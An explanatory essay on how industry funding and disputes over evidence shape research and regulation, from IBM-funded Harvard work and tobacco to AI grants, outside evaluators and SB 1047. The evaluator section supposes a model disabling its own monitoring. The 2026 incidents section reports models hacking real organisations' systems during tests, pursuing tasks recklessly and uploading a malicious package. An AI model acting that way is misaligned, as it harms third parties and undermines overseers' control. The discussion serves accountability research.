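John McDermott, who taught social science at the State University of New York, replied in The New York Review of Books on 31 July 1969 with an essay called "Technology: The Opiate of the Intellectuals". The historian Patrick McCray explains in *Technology* that McDermott's main target was Mesthene's part of the annual report.

McDermott invented the phrase "laissez innover" for the belief he was attacking. Economists had once argued that a free market would correct its own faults and benefit everyone in the long run, and he thought writers like Mesthene now said the same of technology. In his view, the belief suited the people in charge. If society's problems are technical, people with technical training should solve them, and ordinary citizens only get in the way. The experts' jargon then keeps outsiders from following the decisions, and the experts can present themselves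 as problem solvers with no interests of their own.

His main example was the bombing of Vietnam, where staff fed intelligence of very uneven quality into a computer that assigned a probability to each possible target. The procedure looked rational, but the soldiers and civilians it affected could not question it. He also argued that technology was creating a new class conflict in the United States, though he admitted that the evidence for this was "as yet inadequate".

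McDermott's case does not depend on who paid Mesthene. The long passages reprinted in The Awl's *A Theory of Technology* are about a way of thinking that McDermott believed was common among powerful people, whoever funded them, and do not mention IBM.

Mesthene had already discussed the funding in his interview with the student newspaper. He said that IBM had not interfered since 1964 and had helped with research only when his group asked. He also said that IBM had first offered a grant to study automation's effect on employment, which Harvard had refused as too narrow.

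### Whether the money explains the conclusion

If Mesthene's account of the first offer is right, IBM was willing to pay for research on job losses, the subject that could have hurt it most, and the university turned the offer down. This is good evidence that the company did not steer the programme away from that subject. Mesthene had an interest in telling the story that way, but the topics planned in 1964 did include effects on labour.

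The broader question was still much safer for IBM. A study of automation and jobs might have counted the clerks whom computers had put out of work, and newspapers would have printed the number. Nobody can check in the same way whether technology has given people more choice, because the answer depends on which choices a person values. One of the programme's early reports included a complaint, which the advisory committee had not approved, that Harvard was keeping to problems on which people's values did not conflict.

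Some of the programme's work was bad for IBM's business. The company had announced a classroom computer in 1966. Oettinger and Marks (1969) argued in *Run, Computer, Run* that people had underestimated the cost and unreliability of teaching machines, and that schools were far from ready to use them. The book appeared in the programme's own series, Harvard Studies in Technology and Society.

Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who was teaching children on IBM's classroom computer and was not on the programme's staff, defended computers in schools against Anthony Oettinger. In *Discussion-educational technology* (1968) he called Oettinger "extremely pessimistic about the short run". The programme reissued Oettinger's paper with a discussion and a reply as *Educational technology* (1969), so IBM's grant had helped to publish an attack on computers in schools.

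Mesthene wrote that the traditional firm might not always be the basic unit of production and that unions might also lose their role, so he was not simply a spokesman for business.

A later essay in The New York Review of Books criticised Mesthene for assuming that Americans already agreed on their goals, ignoring the protest movements of the 1960s, and treating technology as a force to which society could only adapt. The essayist also found "striking resemblances" between the Harvard programme and a study that Radovan Richta had directed for the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences. This comparison unintentionally provides something like a control group. Richta's group was Marxist and worked in a Communist state, but it too treated technology as the main cause of social change and paid almost no attention to political movements.

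IBM's funding cannot explain the views Mesthene shared with Richta. Both men may have been following a way of thinking common among social scientists in the 1960s. Or each may have been telling a powerful sponsor something it liked to hear, since the Czechoslovak government also had a stake in technical progress.

IBM probably did not change what Mesthene thought. Its money mattered because it gave a fairly conventional view of technology a staff, a book series, conferences for officials and Harvard's name. McDermott had nothing comparable. Letters between IBM and the professors from 1964, when they were agreeing on the question, or papers on how the programme ended could still overturn this judgement. The programme's final review (Harvard University, 1972) covers 1964 to 1972, about two years short of the planned ten.

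### The reviews of passive smoking

One programme cannot show a funding effect, because nobody knows what Mesthene would have written without the grant. Researchers need to compare many studies of the same question, some with industry ties and some without. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made the best-known comparison of this kind in 1998, in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*.

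Barnes and Bero searched medical databases and a collection of conference papers for review articles published between 1980 and 1995, and found 106. A review article sums up other people's research, so the writers were all looking at roughly the same evidence. Assessors judged each article's quality and conclusion without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero then sorted the articles by whether their authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

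| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Without tobacco ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |

Authors with ties were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm. Barnes and Bero also reported the result as an odds ratio. The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2, or 14.5, among authors with ties and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, among the others, which gives a ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for the articles' quality, subject and year, and whether they were peer reviewed, the ratio was 88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 477. The interval is very wide because only two authors with ties disagreed with the industry, but even its low end is a very strong effect.

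No other factor tested predicted an article's conclusion. Better articles were not significantly more likely to find harm, so a reader could not have spotted the sponsored ones by looking for sloppy work. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding sources.

The study is a poor guide to how large the effect might be for AI. It does not show whether funding changed scientists' views or cigarette companies sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. The tobacco companies also all wanted the same answer, while AI companies do not. One company may gain from research showing that AI is harmless to workers, and another from research showing that its model can do a lawyer's job. So a funding effect in AI research could run in opposite directions for different sponsors, and an average over all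 of them might show no effect.

Passive smoking does harm people, so the 29 reviews were wrong as well as favourable to the tobacco industry. Nobody yet knows how many jobs AI will have removed by 2035, so if research on automation favoured its sponsors, that would not show which side was mistaken.

Evidence that industry-funded research leans one way does not show how the lean came about. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco* notes that researchers can examine the tobacco industry's methods only because millions of pages of its documents are public. AI companies have released nothing similar. Researchers could still easily check for a lean by collecting every review of AI and employment since 2022, hiding the authors' names, and comparing the conclusions with the funding. Nobody seems to have done this.

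### Grants from AI companies

AI companies now pay for research on both job losses and loss of control over AI. The table shows some of their larger or more relevant programmes, with the amounts they announced.

| Sponsors | Who gets the money | Amount | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive (2023) | Researchers working on how to control AI more capable than people | $10 million | OpenAI |
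| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists (2023) | Researchers outside the companies who test AI models for dangers | Over $10 million | An outside institute at first, later the companies' own association |
| OpenAI (2025) | Fifteen universities and research institutions | $50 million, partly in computing | OpenAI |
| Anthropic (2025) | Economists studying AI's effects on work | Up to $50,000 each | Anthropic |

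In three of the four programmes the sponsor picks the recipients, which protects researchers' independence less than IBM's arrangement with Harvard in 1964 or Amazon's with the National Science Foundation. Most of the grants are also short. A professor who hopes for another $50,000 next year has more reason to avoid annoying the sponsor than one with ten years of funding. OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI launched the $10 million programme in December 2023 and no longer existed by the following summer.

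Secrecy about funding can matter as much as selection. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced a record score in December. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Epoch also held back a separate set, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but its rivals did not have the same access, and readers could not take that into account.

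Companies also employ economists directly. In December 2025 Wired reported that Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI's economic research team after telling colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Wired's sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI said it had widened its economic research. Anthropic published an awkward finding by its head of economics that AI had done little harm to jobs so far, but that finding was unlikely to hurt its sales.

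### Google and New America

Between 1999 and 2017, the Washington think tank New America received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Schmidt had also chaired its board. Barry Lynn led its Open Markets team, which campaigned against monopolies. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Lynn posted a statement on New America's website praising the decision.

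That August, Kenneth Vogel reported in The New York Times' *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant* that Schmidt had then let New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, know he was unhappy. A few days later, Slaughter told Lynn that his team of about ten people would have to leave. She wrote that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work", but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole".

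Slaughter denied that Google had forced her decision, and said that Lynn had repeatedly failed to work openly with colleagues. Google said that it had not changed its funding because of the statement and that Schmidt had never threatened to cut it. Both denials could be true. A year earlier, before a conference on monopolies that Lynn was organising, Slaughter had reminded him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and urged him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others".

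A sponsor does not need to threaten a think tank whose president is already worried about the next gift, so the absence of a threat is poor evidence of independence. The dispute was about monopoly, not automation, but the president of a think tank with technology companies among its donors would have the same worry if a staff member called for a tax on AI. The disclosures that might warn readers are inconsistent. New America and the Brookings Institution list their donors in bands by size of gift, while ITIF publishes no amounts.

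### How many AI researchers have industry ties

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla tried to count AI researchers' ties to technology companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares those companies with the tobacco industry. They looked at computer science professors working on AI at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. About half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money directly from large technology companies. The share rose above four-fifths when they included professors who had worked for such a company or held a company-funded studentship.

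The second figure is weaker evidence of industry influence than it seems. Many computer scientists have spent a summer at Google or Microsoft, and a professor who did so at 24 does not obviously owe the company anything at 50. The Abdallas measured professors' ties to companies, not whether their writing was biased, so their work is not equivalent to Barnes and Bero's, despite the comparison with tobacco.

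Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. Even a professor who refuses industry grants may therefore have to study systems that companies built, and will teach students who expect to work for those companies.

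Researchers who use a company's model also have to accept its terms, and some companies' rules against misuse ban much of what a safety tester has to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test models for dangers in good faith.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators are outside groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, including signs that people might lose control of the models. They usually need more access than customers get, so the model's developer decides what they can see. In the autumn of 2026, two companies widened that access and published some of the terms.

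Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

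These terms are much better than those of the cot death review, in which the sponsor's comments changed the conclusion, because the company can remove words but not add its own. How much a redaction hides depends on who decides what is confidential. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model tried to switch off its own monitoring in 40 of 1,000 tests. The company could reasonably remove the description of the monitoring, because it would help an attacker. If it could also remove the number 40, the published report would omit its main result. Readers can judge how much a redaction hides only if the evaluators mark where they have cut something and say whether the cut affects their conclusions.

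A report published two months after a model's release comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The agency that supervises American national banks gets its income from fees on those banks, but the banks must pay them regardless of its findings. However, bank examiners' reports are confidential, while METR can publish, so the public may learn more from METR's weaker arrangement.

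### Why researchers take the money

The strongest reason to take companies' money is that some research would not happen without it. Few private donors care about testing AI models, although some philanthropists fund groups that work on AI risk, and government programmes have been small. In 2023 the National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems, a quarter of which came from a philanthropy. Some questions also can't be answered with money alone, because outsiders can't test a company's model before release unless the company gives them access.

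Another argument is that if a firm's product may harm people, it is fairer for the firm to pay for the research than for taxpayers to. Company money and data can also help critics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to show that young workers' employment was falling where AI replaces tasks, and Oettinger attacked classroom computers in a series supported by an IBM grant. A university that refused all such money might protect its independence but have no research to publish.

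These are good reasons for companies to pay, but companies can do so without choosing the researchers. The Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have funded the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, in roughly equal parts since 1980. Neither controls its findings. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two large studies that had linked fine soot to early deaths, and demanded the data. The institute chose a team to reanalyse the studies, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results, which helped justify stricter pollution rules.

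AI companies could set up something similar for research on jobs or loss of control. It would need a government willing to pay half and companies willing to keep paying after a result like that one.

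## Disputing the evidence of harm

The industry groups that attacked the soot studies in the 1990s used a method that other industries had developed long before. When research suggests that a product is dangerous, its makers can ask for more research before anyone acts, point to other causes, insist on a standard of proof that no study can meet, or predict that regulation will cost more than the harm. These are all sensible replies to a weak study, but companies have also used them against strong ones, and outsiders often can't tell at the time which kind of study is under attack.

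### The cigarette makers' committee

On 15 December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, alarmed by two studies linking smoking to lung cancer. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they and the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to keep telling people that nobody had proved smoking causes disease. Three weeks later the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced* reports that 14 companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement, which was meant to reach about 43 million people.

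The committee did fund research, for more than forty years. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that it became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Much of the research was about how cancer develops in general, and it allowed the companies to say that the question was still open.

In private, the tobacco companies were much less uncertain. Three British tobacco scientists toured the American industry's laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a publicist at the industry's lobbying body, told its president that for nearly twenty years the strategy had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch, a wiki about public relations, reproduces the passage from the court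 findings in the government's racketeering case. In that case, the Department of Justice (2003) had argued that the companies' joint enterprise began with the committee, and in 2006 the judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

An honest sceptic could have written most of the "Frank Statement" in 1954, but the internal records show that the companies were not sincere.

### Computer screens and pregnancy

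Office video display terminals, which were screens and keyboards connected to a computer, started a similar dispute in the 1980s, and this time the industry was right about a good deal. About 7 million Americans worked at one in 1980, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Unions and women's groups suspected that the terminals caused cataracts, miscarriages, eyestrain and painful hands.

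At a hearing in 1981, IBM's John Rankine said he was sure that screens posed no radiation hazard, according to Microwave News, a newsletter about radiation. The Newspaper Guild, a journalists' union, asked for a full government-funded study. The industry considered the matter closed, whereas in the tobacco dispute the companies called for more research.

Foster (1993), in *Miscarriage and Video Display Terminals*, dates the fear that screens harmed pregnancies to around 1980, when newspapers reported clusters of miscarriages and other problems among women who used them. Such clusters are weak evidence of harm because they also occur by chance. If 15 percent of pregnancies end in miscarriage, an office with ten pregnancies has about a 1 in 100 chance of five or more miscarriages. Among 2,000 such offices, about 20 would have that many with no common cause, and those are the offices that would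 contact a reporter.

Better studies did not settle the dispute quickly. Microwave News (1986) reported that Swedish researchers had exposed pregnant mice to magnetic pulses like those from a screen. At the higher strength, 3.3 percent of the fetuses had malformations, against 0.7 percent of the unexposed ones. But each group had only 230 to 340 fetuses, so 0.7 percent was about two fetuses, and the normal rate for that strain was 1.4 percent. Sweden's safety board announced the result at a press conference. Two weeks later it published a second analysis, which also counted dead and resorbed fetuses and found no harmful effect, a reversal one Swedish scientist called "political business".

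In 1988 researchers at the health care company Kaiser Permanente published a study of 1,583 pregnant women in California. Those who had used screens for more than 20 hours a week in early pregnancy had nearly twice the odds of miscarriage as working women who had not used them. The finding caused understandable alarm, but the researchers had asked about screen use after the pregnancies ended, so women who had miscarried might have searched their memories harder for a cause.

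The most convincing evidence came from the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Its researchers compared telephone operators who looked up numbers on screens with operators who used other equipment. Among the screen users, 14.8 percent reported miscarriages, against 15.9 percent of the others, according to *VDT News* (1991), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Allowing for chance, a screen user's odds of miscarriage could have been anywhere from 37 percent lower to 38 percent higher. No study of that size could exclude a small risk, so campaigners who wanted to keep the alarm going could have demanded a bigger one, and they can set an impossible standard of proof as easily as companies can.

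A NIOSH follow-up (1997) found no increase in premature or underweight babies either. *NIOSH says VDTs not a threat to pregnant women* (1998) called the results a major counterpoint to the suspicions of many health professionals and union leaders.

The industry had resisted this research, although the findings ended up supporting the companies' position. BellSouth, whose operators NIOSH wanted to interview, objected to the study's design, and the White House budget office made the researchers drop questions about fertility and stress before it would approve the questionnaire.

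Some businesses also profited from the alarm. The U.S. Army's *Safety and Comfort*, a training text, describes radiation shields that attached to the front of a screen with Velcro, and mentions vendors' reports that whole Californian municipalities were buying them. It also repeats Carnegie Mellon's advice to practise "prudent avoidance", which means taking cheap precautions until the science is clear. IBM took a similar approach in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). It cut the radiation from its newest terminals because customers, particularly in Europe, had asked for it, while repeating that there was no evidence of a hazard.

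### Laws in Suffolk County and San Francisco

Unions acted before the pregnancy studies were done, because they had other complaints about screens. In June 1988 Suffolk County, on Long Island, passed the first American law on screen work in private companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), its main terms required firms with more than 20 terminals to give people who spent over 26 hours a week at a terminal a 15-minute break, or different work, after every three hours. The firms also had to pay 80 percent of the cost of annual eye tests and any glasses needed.

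Mogensen (1999), in *Glued to the Tube*, gives an account friendly to the unions. Opponents of the bill included AT&T, New York Telephone, the aircraft maker Grumman, the state's bankers and a group of forty property developers. The New York Times called the bill "bizarre" in an editorial, and newspapers were heavy users of screens. The county executive, Patrick Halpin, had promised to sign such a law when unions backed his election. He vetoed the bill after business leaders told him they would leave the county or not move there. The legislators overrode his veto by 13 votes to 5.

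Northwest Airlines then cancelled a plan to move 180 jobs to the county, the insurer Metropolitan Life dropped 200 new posts, and New York Telephone froze hiring. Mogensen found that New York Telephone and Metropolitan Life had made their decisions before the bill passed, and that few firms, if any, left. A county survey found that the vast majority were complying.

Four local businesses sued over a New York county's law on computer screens at work, and a judge blocked its eye-care provision just before it took effect. The businesses' lawyers argued that there was no proof that screens were harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. County Law Governing Use of VDTs in Workplace Blocked*. The judge overturned the provision in December 1989 because he thought the county had no authority over such matters, not because of the medical evidence. An appeal court agreed that the state's labour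 law pre-empted the provision, according to Leagle, a site that publishes court decisions.

San Francisco passed a similar law in December 1990. It covered about 56,000 workers, and executives had said the original bill could cost companies up to $85 million, according to Time. That is about $1,500 a worker. After amendments, employers had to spend at most $250 on each existing workstation, or $14 million if every covered worker had one. In New York City, Mayor Koch estimated that a bill for city employees would cost $10 million to $30 million, while the city council estimated $3 million.

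Pacific Bell, a telephone company, planned to spend about $8 million to bring its offices throughout California up to the city's standard, including offices the law did not cover. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Balancing Costs, Savings of VDT Safety* (1991), one reason was that treating injured workers was also becoming expensive. A prediction of what a safety rule will cost is of little use unless it subtracts the cost of the injuries the rule would prevent.

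A judge struck down the San Francisco law in February 1992, less than three weeks after its first phase began, ruling that only the state could regulate workplace safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Overturns S.F.'s Landmark VDT Safety Law* (1992) reports that the plaintiffs were two small firms, and that IBM and other large companies had helped to pay their legal fees. Businesses had asked for one state or federal standard in place of many local ones. That was a fair request, but California's safety agency had spent years resisting any rule on screens. In 1997 the state adopted a rule on repetitive strain, which applies only after doctors have diagnosed injuries in at least two people doing the same job.

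### The federal ergonomics rule

In 1999 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, proposed a national rule on ergonomics, the fitting of work to the human body. Employers had said they wanted a uniform standard, but the Center for Office Technology, an association of employers and equipment manufacturers, wanted the agency to start again.

In EHS Today's *Office Industry Wants to Send Ergonomics Standard Back to Drawing Board* (2000), the Center's executive director, P. J. Edington, said that offices accounted for only 0.6 percent of reported injuries and illnesses in 1997, that OSHA's estimate of $700 a year for each workplace was far too low, and that voluntary programmes had already cut repeated strain cases by 24 percent in four years.

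The fall was real, but a 24 percent drop from the 1994 peak of 332,000 cases in government figures leaves about 252,000, more than five times the 45,000 recorded in 1986. Some of the earlier rise probably came from employers keeping better records. The 0.6 percent figure is a share of all injuries, including falls and crushed fingers, so it does not show how likely an office worker was to be hurt. In the same decade, the Communications Workers of America surveyed more than 8,000 members and found that repetitive strain was increasing (CWA's *VDT Survey Reveals Catastrophic Results*), but people with sore wrists are more likely to answer such a survey.

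The National Coalition on Ergonomics, a group of more than 300 associations and businesses that included the Center, said the rule "lacks sound science". In 1999 the House of Representatives had voted to make OSHA wait for a review by the National Academies, but OSHA issued the final rule in November 2000, before the review came out in January 2001. The review panel concluded that conditions at work contribute to disorders of the back and arms, that employers can reduce these disorders, and that the disorders cost the country around $50 billion a year.

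In March 2001 Congress repealed the rule anyway, and President Bush signed the repeal. The law that Congress used also bars OSHA from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. Some opponents objected to the rule's breadth, which the Academies had not endorsed, but one of the main arguments had been that the research was missing, and few votes changed once it was available. OSHA had estimated annual costs of $4.5 billion and benefits of $9.1 billion, while some business estimates of the cost were above $100 billion. These estimates were never tested, because Congress repealed the rule before employers had to comply.

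### Which doubts were right

The dispute over strained hands and necks was harder to settle than the one over pregnancy. In 1990 Michael Smith, an engineering professor, and the Communications Workers surveyed telephone company staff. Workers whose computers tracked their output were 112 percent more likely to report stiff or sore wrists than colleagues in the same jobs without tracking. O. Bruce Dickerson, director of the Center for Office Technology, thought it was "much too soon" to blame the monitoring and said workplaces had many sources of stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Monitoring of VDT Work Leads to More Injuries, Study Says* (1990). He had a point, because only 762 of the 2,900 workers sent the questionnaire returned it. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health, notes that most research on such problems relied on workers' own reports of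 symptoms, without medical examinations.

Later, Gerr and colleagues (2002), in *A Prospective Study of Computer Users*, tracked 632 newly hired workers and found that more than half reported muscle or joint symptoms within a year. Andersen and colleagues (2003), in *Computer Use and Carpal Tunnel Syndrome*, followed almost 7,000 Danish technical workers. They found no significant link between keyboard use and symptoms of carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist, but did find one for people who used a mouse more than 20 hours a week.

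The remedies had mixed results. *Prevention of musculoskeletal disorders among VDT users* is the final report on a federally funded trial that randomly assigned about 440 keyboard users to one of two sets of posture advice or to none. The advice made no significant difference, partly because many people could not adjust their desks to follow it. In a small study of data-entry clerks at the US tax agency, four extra five-minute breaks a day reduced discomfort and eyestrain without reducing the work done. On this evidence, the breaks in the local laws were probably more useful than much of the official advice on posture.

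| Alleged harm | The industry's position | What later studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Miscarriage, small or premature babies | No evidence | No increase among screen users. The industry was right |
| Radiation damage to the eyes | No hazard | No such damage. The industry was right |
| Eyestrain | No proof that screens do harm | Common, though it does not last. The industry was wrong |
| Carpal tunnel syndrome from typing | Many other causes | Weak link to keyboards, some link to heavy mouse use. The industry was mostly right |
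| Pain in the neck, shoulders and arms | Too soon to say | Very common, and working conditions contribute. The industry was wrong by 2001 at the latest |

Nobody seems to have found a screen-industry memo like Panzer's, and a neutral reader in 1988 could have shared the companies' doubts. *Computers in the workplace* (1988), a Christian Science Monitor editorial that sympathised with the workers, called the medical research "not yet definitive". But employers' forecast that business would flee proved wrong in its only test, in Suffolk County.

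### The "Luddite Award"

Some groups in the AI debate began by mocking the people who raised the alarm. In January 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for more research on keeping AI safe and useful. A year later the think tank ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, to "alarmists" who warned of an AI catastrophe. The public voted on the nominees, which also included campaigners against autonomous weapons and states that had restricted number plate cameras.

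The label did not fit the winners, since Musk had helped found OpenAI a few weeks before and many of the researchers who signed the letter built AI systems for a living. The signers were also asking for research, which companies usually request when they want to delay regulation. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, made a proper argument a few months later in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wrote that machines with human-like general intelligence were a very long way off, if they were possible at all, and that frightening the public could cause AI research to lose support.

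In 2016 that was a common view among experts, and ITIF was entitled to argue for it. But like the warnings, ITIF's argument depended on a forecast of how fast AI would progress, and progress has been far faster than ITIF expected. Giving one side of a dispute about forecasts a prize for foolishness also discourages people from saying what they think, particularly academics who care about their reputations.

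### California's SB 1047

The first big legislative fight about catastrophic AI risk came in 2024, over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It was aimed at "critical harms" and did not deal with jobs. Critical harms meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a biological weapon, an attack on infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight.

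OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told the governor in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. Both sides made claims that readers could check against the bill's text.

| Claim | Made by | Final text of the bill |
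|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison | Opponents | An earlier draft made it perjury to lie knowingly in a safety certificate. Legislators removed this in August |
| It would crush start-ups | Opponents | It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from a covered model |
| It would end freely downloadable models, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy | Opponents | The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, but developers still had to guard against misuse of some altered copies |
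| Talent and companies would leave California | Opponents | The duties did not depend on where a company had its offices |
| It only required what companies had already promised | Supporters | Companies had promised to test their models. The bill added audits, protection for whistleblowers and lawsuits by the state |

The opponents look worse here, though they had better grounds at the start. The first draft had no cost threshold, and its wording could have covered cheaper models that matched the performance of the largest ones. Their complaints improved the bill, but many opponents then kept campaigning against the parts that legislators had fixed. The objection about downloadable models remained partly valid to the end, because a developer who publishes a model cannot stop others from removing its safeguards.

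The threat to leave California resembles the one in Suffolk County, where a phone company could escape the law by moving screen jobs to the next county. But an AI company that moved to Texas could not escape California's law if it kept selling to Californians.

The underlying disagreement was about how much proof a government needs. Suppose five developers each spent $10 million a year complying with the bill, or $50 million in all. For a disaster at the bill's $500 million threshold, that spending would be worthwhile only if the law cut the yearly chance of one by at least ten percentage points. For a $50 billion disaster, a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. No experiment can measure a change that small in the chance of something that has never happened, so those who called the bill too expensive and those who called it cheap insurance were both relying on a judgement about the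 worst case.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

On 12 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI, which opposed it, released a model called o1-preview. The company rated the model's risk for chemical and biological weapons as "medium" because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, a finding that supported one of the bill's premises. Opponents could cite the same assessment, because OpenAI also judged that the model gave little help to people without expertise.

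A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In effect, legislators responded to the demand for better evidence by requiring companies to provide some of it.

### The incident reports of 2026

By then the companies' own tests were producing more awkward findings. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

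In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

A sceptic can fairly say that people caused these incidents. Someone misconfigured a test, the models did the hacking that the test asked for, and nothing on the scale of SB 1047's critical harms followed. Blaming human error is a weaker reply here than pointing to other causes was in the dispute over monitored telephone workers, because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not why they ignored evidence that the targets were real. Loss of control would probably involve this combination of human error and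 a system that carries on regardless.

Researchers cannot estimate a rate from four incidents alone. They would also need to know how many similar tests the companies ran, how many models noticed the mistake and stopped, and whether anyone was looking for failures in the other cases. Only the companies have most of this information. Anthropic's four cases also leave out a separate incident that British government testers reported, so a company's own list can be incomplete even when the company is candid.

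### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Critics of AI companies often compare them with cigarette makers, but the comparison is weakest on the evidence of harm. By 1954 the American Cancer Society was following almost 190,000 men, and it found that the smokers among them were dying at a markedly higher rate. The cigarette companies were disputing evidence based on deaths that researchers had counted. Loss of control of AI has not happened on any large scale, so researchers have no such count, and a person who doubts the forecasts may be arguing in good faith. The evidence on job losses falls in between, because economists can measure the losses in payroll records but have trouble separating the effects of AI from those of interest rates.

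The lack of a count also makes waiting for proof much more dangerous with AI than it was with screens. If NIOSH had found in 1991 that screens caused miscarriages, employers could have replaced them. A government that waits for a measured death rate from uncontrolled AI might not get the chance to act.

AI companies also differ from the cigarette makers, whose executives publicly denied a danger they believed in. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them have since opposed particular laws to reduce that risk. They may sincerely prefer a federal law, or they may want credit for their concern without being regulated. Anthropic deserves some credit for endorsing SB 53 and publishing its models' failures, but it supported SB 1047 only after legislators had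 softened it, and both bills suited a company that already did much of what they required.

The comparison fits better for investors and trade associations that call the risks imaginary, as long as they privately believe otherwise, but there is no public evidence that they do. The British visitors' report of 1958 is the kind of evidence that would show this, and it took roughly forty years to reach the public, mainly through lawsuits. Employees of AI companies who know of a similar gap between what their employers believe and say could reveal it much sooner, and SB 53 would legally protect some of them if they did.

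## Mass publicity and election spending

Companies that dispute a study are mostly trying to convince officials, judges and journalists, but an industry can also appeal directly to the public. In the 1940s and 1950s, the National Association of Manufacturers did this with posters, and with television programmes and a travelling exhibition that both centred on machines. Before the November 2026 elections, AI companies and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars on campaign advertisements, many of which never mentioned AI.

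### Posters, television and a travelling exhibition

By the end of the 1930s NAM was supplying employers with publicity to use on their workers. According to Hagley Library, it circulated 11 million leaflets for employees, 2 million cartoons and 4.5 million copies of newspaper columns by pro-business economists, and about 18 million people saw its films. In about 1943 it added a set of ten posters called "American Way", which Hagley Library describes as part of the effort to discredit the New Deal and labour unions.

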